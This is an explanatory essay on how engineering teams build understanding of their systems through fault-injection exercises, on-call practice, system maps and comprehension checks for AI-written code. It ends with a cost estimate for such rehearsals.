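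The messaging company Slack began injecting faults regularly in January 2018. Slack's *Disasterpiece Theater* explains that the organisers of each exercise must first write down a specific prediction, such as that shutting down a main database will slow dependent requests for 20 seconds and cause fewer than 1,000 requests to fail. They cause the fault in a development environment first, and repeat it on the live service only if the result is reassuring. Afterwards the group discusses what surprised them and which documents and dashboards were wrong.

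A written prediction makes it harder to decide afterwards that the result was obvious. Google's Search team does something similar every quarter. It asks everyone to guess what will happen and why, then gradually cripples a group of machines. The exercise regularly exposes new bugs.

Most of Slack's first few dozen exercises went roughly as planned. One exception followed a real incident in which Confabulator, the tool for changing Slack's configuration, stopped working. To find out why, engineers cut Confabulator off from Slack and submitted a change that would have no effect. Its developers had given it an emergency mode for Slack outages, which skipped a check that needed Slack. But even in emergency mode, Confabulator tried to post a notice in a Slack channel. It waited so long for the post to succeed that the request timed out before changing anything.

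Slack's engineers found another fault while reviewing the plan for an exercise, before they had broken anything. They realised that a cache machine could return to service with outdated data, and confirmed this in the development environment. Some of the benefit of fault injection therefore comes from having to think through what should happen.

### Failures that nobody imagines

Engineers can inject only faults they have thought of, though they can make a rehearsal more realistic by surprising people. During a game day described in O'Reilly's *Real Breaking*, a team spent four to five hours on scenarios that mostly imitated failures it had seen before. The organisers then told everyone the exercise was over and decided to test the fallbacks as well.

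The choice matters less when the fault is large, because its effects can surprise even the organisers. Google has run DiRT disaster exercises since 2006, according to O'Reilly's *Google DiRT*. Krishnan's *Weathering the Unexpected* (2012) describes one in which the organisers simulated an earthquake by shutting down a data centre near the company's headquarters. Some teams moved their services to their own workstations, but the organisers had disconnected the headquarters too. The outage also disrupted authentication systems, which locked most teams out of their workstations.

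DiRT keeps some experts and leaders out of the response to test whether others can manage without them. In the first exercise, only one person found the emergency communications plan and joined the right conference call. In the next, more than 100 did, and they discovered that the call could hold only 40. These figures show an improvement in finding a plan, but they don't measure whether people got better at restoring a service.

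These exercises are expensive. DiRT takes hundreds of people several days, and it has caused accidental outages and some lost revenue. Automated fault injection is cheaper. *Controlled chaos fault injection testing*, by an engineer at the video game company Riot Games, compares it to simulating ten years of failures in a few hours. Such tests can make software more reliable, but engineers probably learn little from them unless they have to predict or investigate the results.

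### Builders on call and maps of the system

A company can also put the people who build a program on call for it. They already know many of the reasons behind its design, and they learn from each incident how it behaves with real customers. In the planted-error experiment, people found errors much faster in code they had written themselves than in unfamiliar code. This suggests builders will diagnose faults in their own programs faster, but it doesn't show that they will understand how those programs affect other programs. The advantage may shrink if AI wrote most of the code. Being on call also interrupts the builders' work and makes them lose sleep.

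Engineers who build a system may need training in how to respond to incidents. Van Winkel (2024) said in a conference talk that Google had opened its course for reliability engineers to other engineers and automatically invited those about to go on call. In a survey, participants said they liked the practical exercises, but their opinions can't show whether they became faster at ending outages. Google also recommends that newcomers first receive copies of real alerts while someone else is responsible, so that they can follow an incident without pressure. Later, some teams let the newcomer lead while an experienced engineer diagnoses the problem independently and helps if necessary.

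Better displays could reduce what responders have to remember. In the online shop, a graph of payment requests beside one of orders would have made the repeated requests obvious. A map of which program calls which could help responders trace a problem beyond their own component. The closest experimental support is from the phaser panel, where people who knew which control acted on which path needed far fewer actions than those who didn't, but a map of several hundred programs would be much harder to use.

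Hand-drawn maps also go out of date. Google deals with this partly by having newcomers redraw them. In one class, students imagine that the whole Google News team has disappeared and must work out how the service runs by tracing a request through it. Each student then diagrams a system they will be on call for and presents it to a senior engineer. The student usually misses some details, and the senior engineer may find that the system has changed since they last looked. The Search team also asks newcomers to rewrite the most outdated parts of its training guide.

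Software can keep a dependency map current by recording live traffic, but the map can't show the effect of an event that hasn't happened yet. Before Google's 2025 outage, such a map might have shown that many copies of Service Control used the same database, but not that restarting them all at once would overload it.

### Explaining AI-written code before release

Engineers who build a system themselves learn about it as they go. Great Circle, a consultancy, argued in June 2026 that companies using AI to write code have to replace this learning deliberately, with rehearsals, walkthroughs of recent changes and tools that trace requests between programs. The argument is plausible, but Great Circle sells help with incidents and offers no supporting data.

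The engineers whose articles Tavantzis and colleagues reviewed also suggest writing down what a change is for, why they chose this approach, which alternatives they considered and where it might fail. One sentence about the bank's slow evenings would have warned the engineer who shortened the shop's wait. The same engineers suggest keeping changes small, which makes them easier to review and to undo separately. One writer never generates more code than they can review in one sitting.

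The third is a comprehension check, which requires someone to explain a change before release. The explanation should cover how the code can fail as well as how it normally works. One engineer suggests setting up a coding agent to quiz the developer and block the change until they can explain it. Another proposes a quarterly audit in which two engineers try to explain each AI-written file that changes often.

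Tavantzis and colleagues collected these ideas but did not test them, and they call for experiments on whether recorded reasons help people understand AI-generated code. In the Trio experiment, the two people who questioned a chatbot about the code it had written scored well on the quiz. This is very weak evidence for a compulsory check, because only two people worked this way and they chose to do so.

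Developers could also pass a check by repeating the AI's explanation, and they would have more reason to do so if managers used the results to judge them. Tavantzis and colleagues therefore advise against linking comprehension scores to individual performance. They also suggest treating a missing explanation as a gap to fill rather than a reason to reject the change.

Checking every pull request would take a lot of time. At the company studied by He and colleagues, the average developer made 44.3 a month. If explaining each one took ten minutes, it would take each developer more than seven hours a month, plus the time of any colleague who listened. A company could limit the checks to sensitive areas. One writer lists logins, payments, data deletion and database migrations as needing especially close human attention.

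It is hard to know which changes are dangerous. Google describes an outage caused by a configuration change that engineers had tested less strictly because they did not consider it risky. The change made programs across the company crash repeatedly.

### What four hours a month would have to save

In an invented example, eight engineers each spend four hours a month on rehearsals and postmortems, at $120 an hour. That is 8 × 4 × 12 = 384 hours, or $46,080 a year, which the practices must save to pay for themselves. Four hours a month is roughly one long Wheel of Misfortune session a week. Great Circle suggests a shorter version that takes ten minutes of a weekly meeting, which would cost the same team $8,320 a year.

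| Time spent | Minutes of outage it must save each year at $1,000 a minute | Minutes it must save each year at $50 a minute |
|---|---|---|
| Four hours a month | 46 | 922 |
| Ten minutes a week | 8 | 166 |

The service in the previous section had 100 incidents a year and about 7,700 minutes of disruption when its engineers understood it poorly. To cover its cost, the four-hour programme would have to remove about 0.6% of that disruption if each minute costs $1,000, or 12% if each minute costs $50. In that example, better understanding shortened each of the hardest incidents by 540 minutes, so two such reductions a year would be enough even at $50 a minute. Nobody has shown that four hours a month can improve understanding that much.

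The company would also struggle to tell from its records whether the programme had worked, because incident durations vary so much. Rehearsals could provide a better test. The company could choose half of its engineers at random to take part, and later time both halves on the same injected fault.

The calculation leaves out some large benefits. Engineers who understand the system may make safer changes and so cause fewer incidents, and they may also need less time for ordinary work on the code. If an outage costs $1,000 a minute, preventing one that would have lasted 46 minutes would cover the year's cost.

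It also leaves out some costs. Someone has to prepare the scenarios, and the engineers could have spent the time building something worth more than their wages. If a rehearsal accidentally caused a ten-minute outage at $1,000 a minute, the programme would have to save 56 minutes a year rather than 46. What engineers learn also loses value as the system changes, so a company that doubles the number of changes it releases may have to rehearse more often to maintain the same level of understanding.
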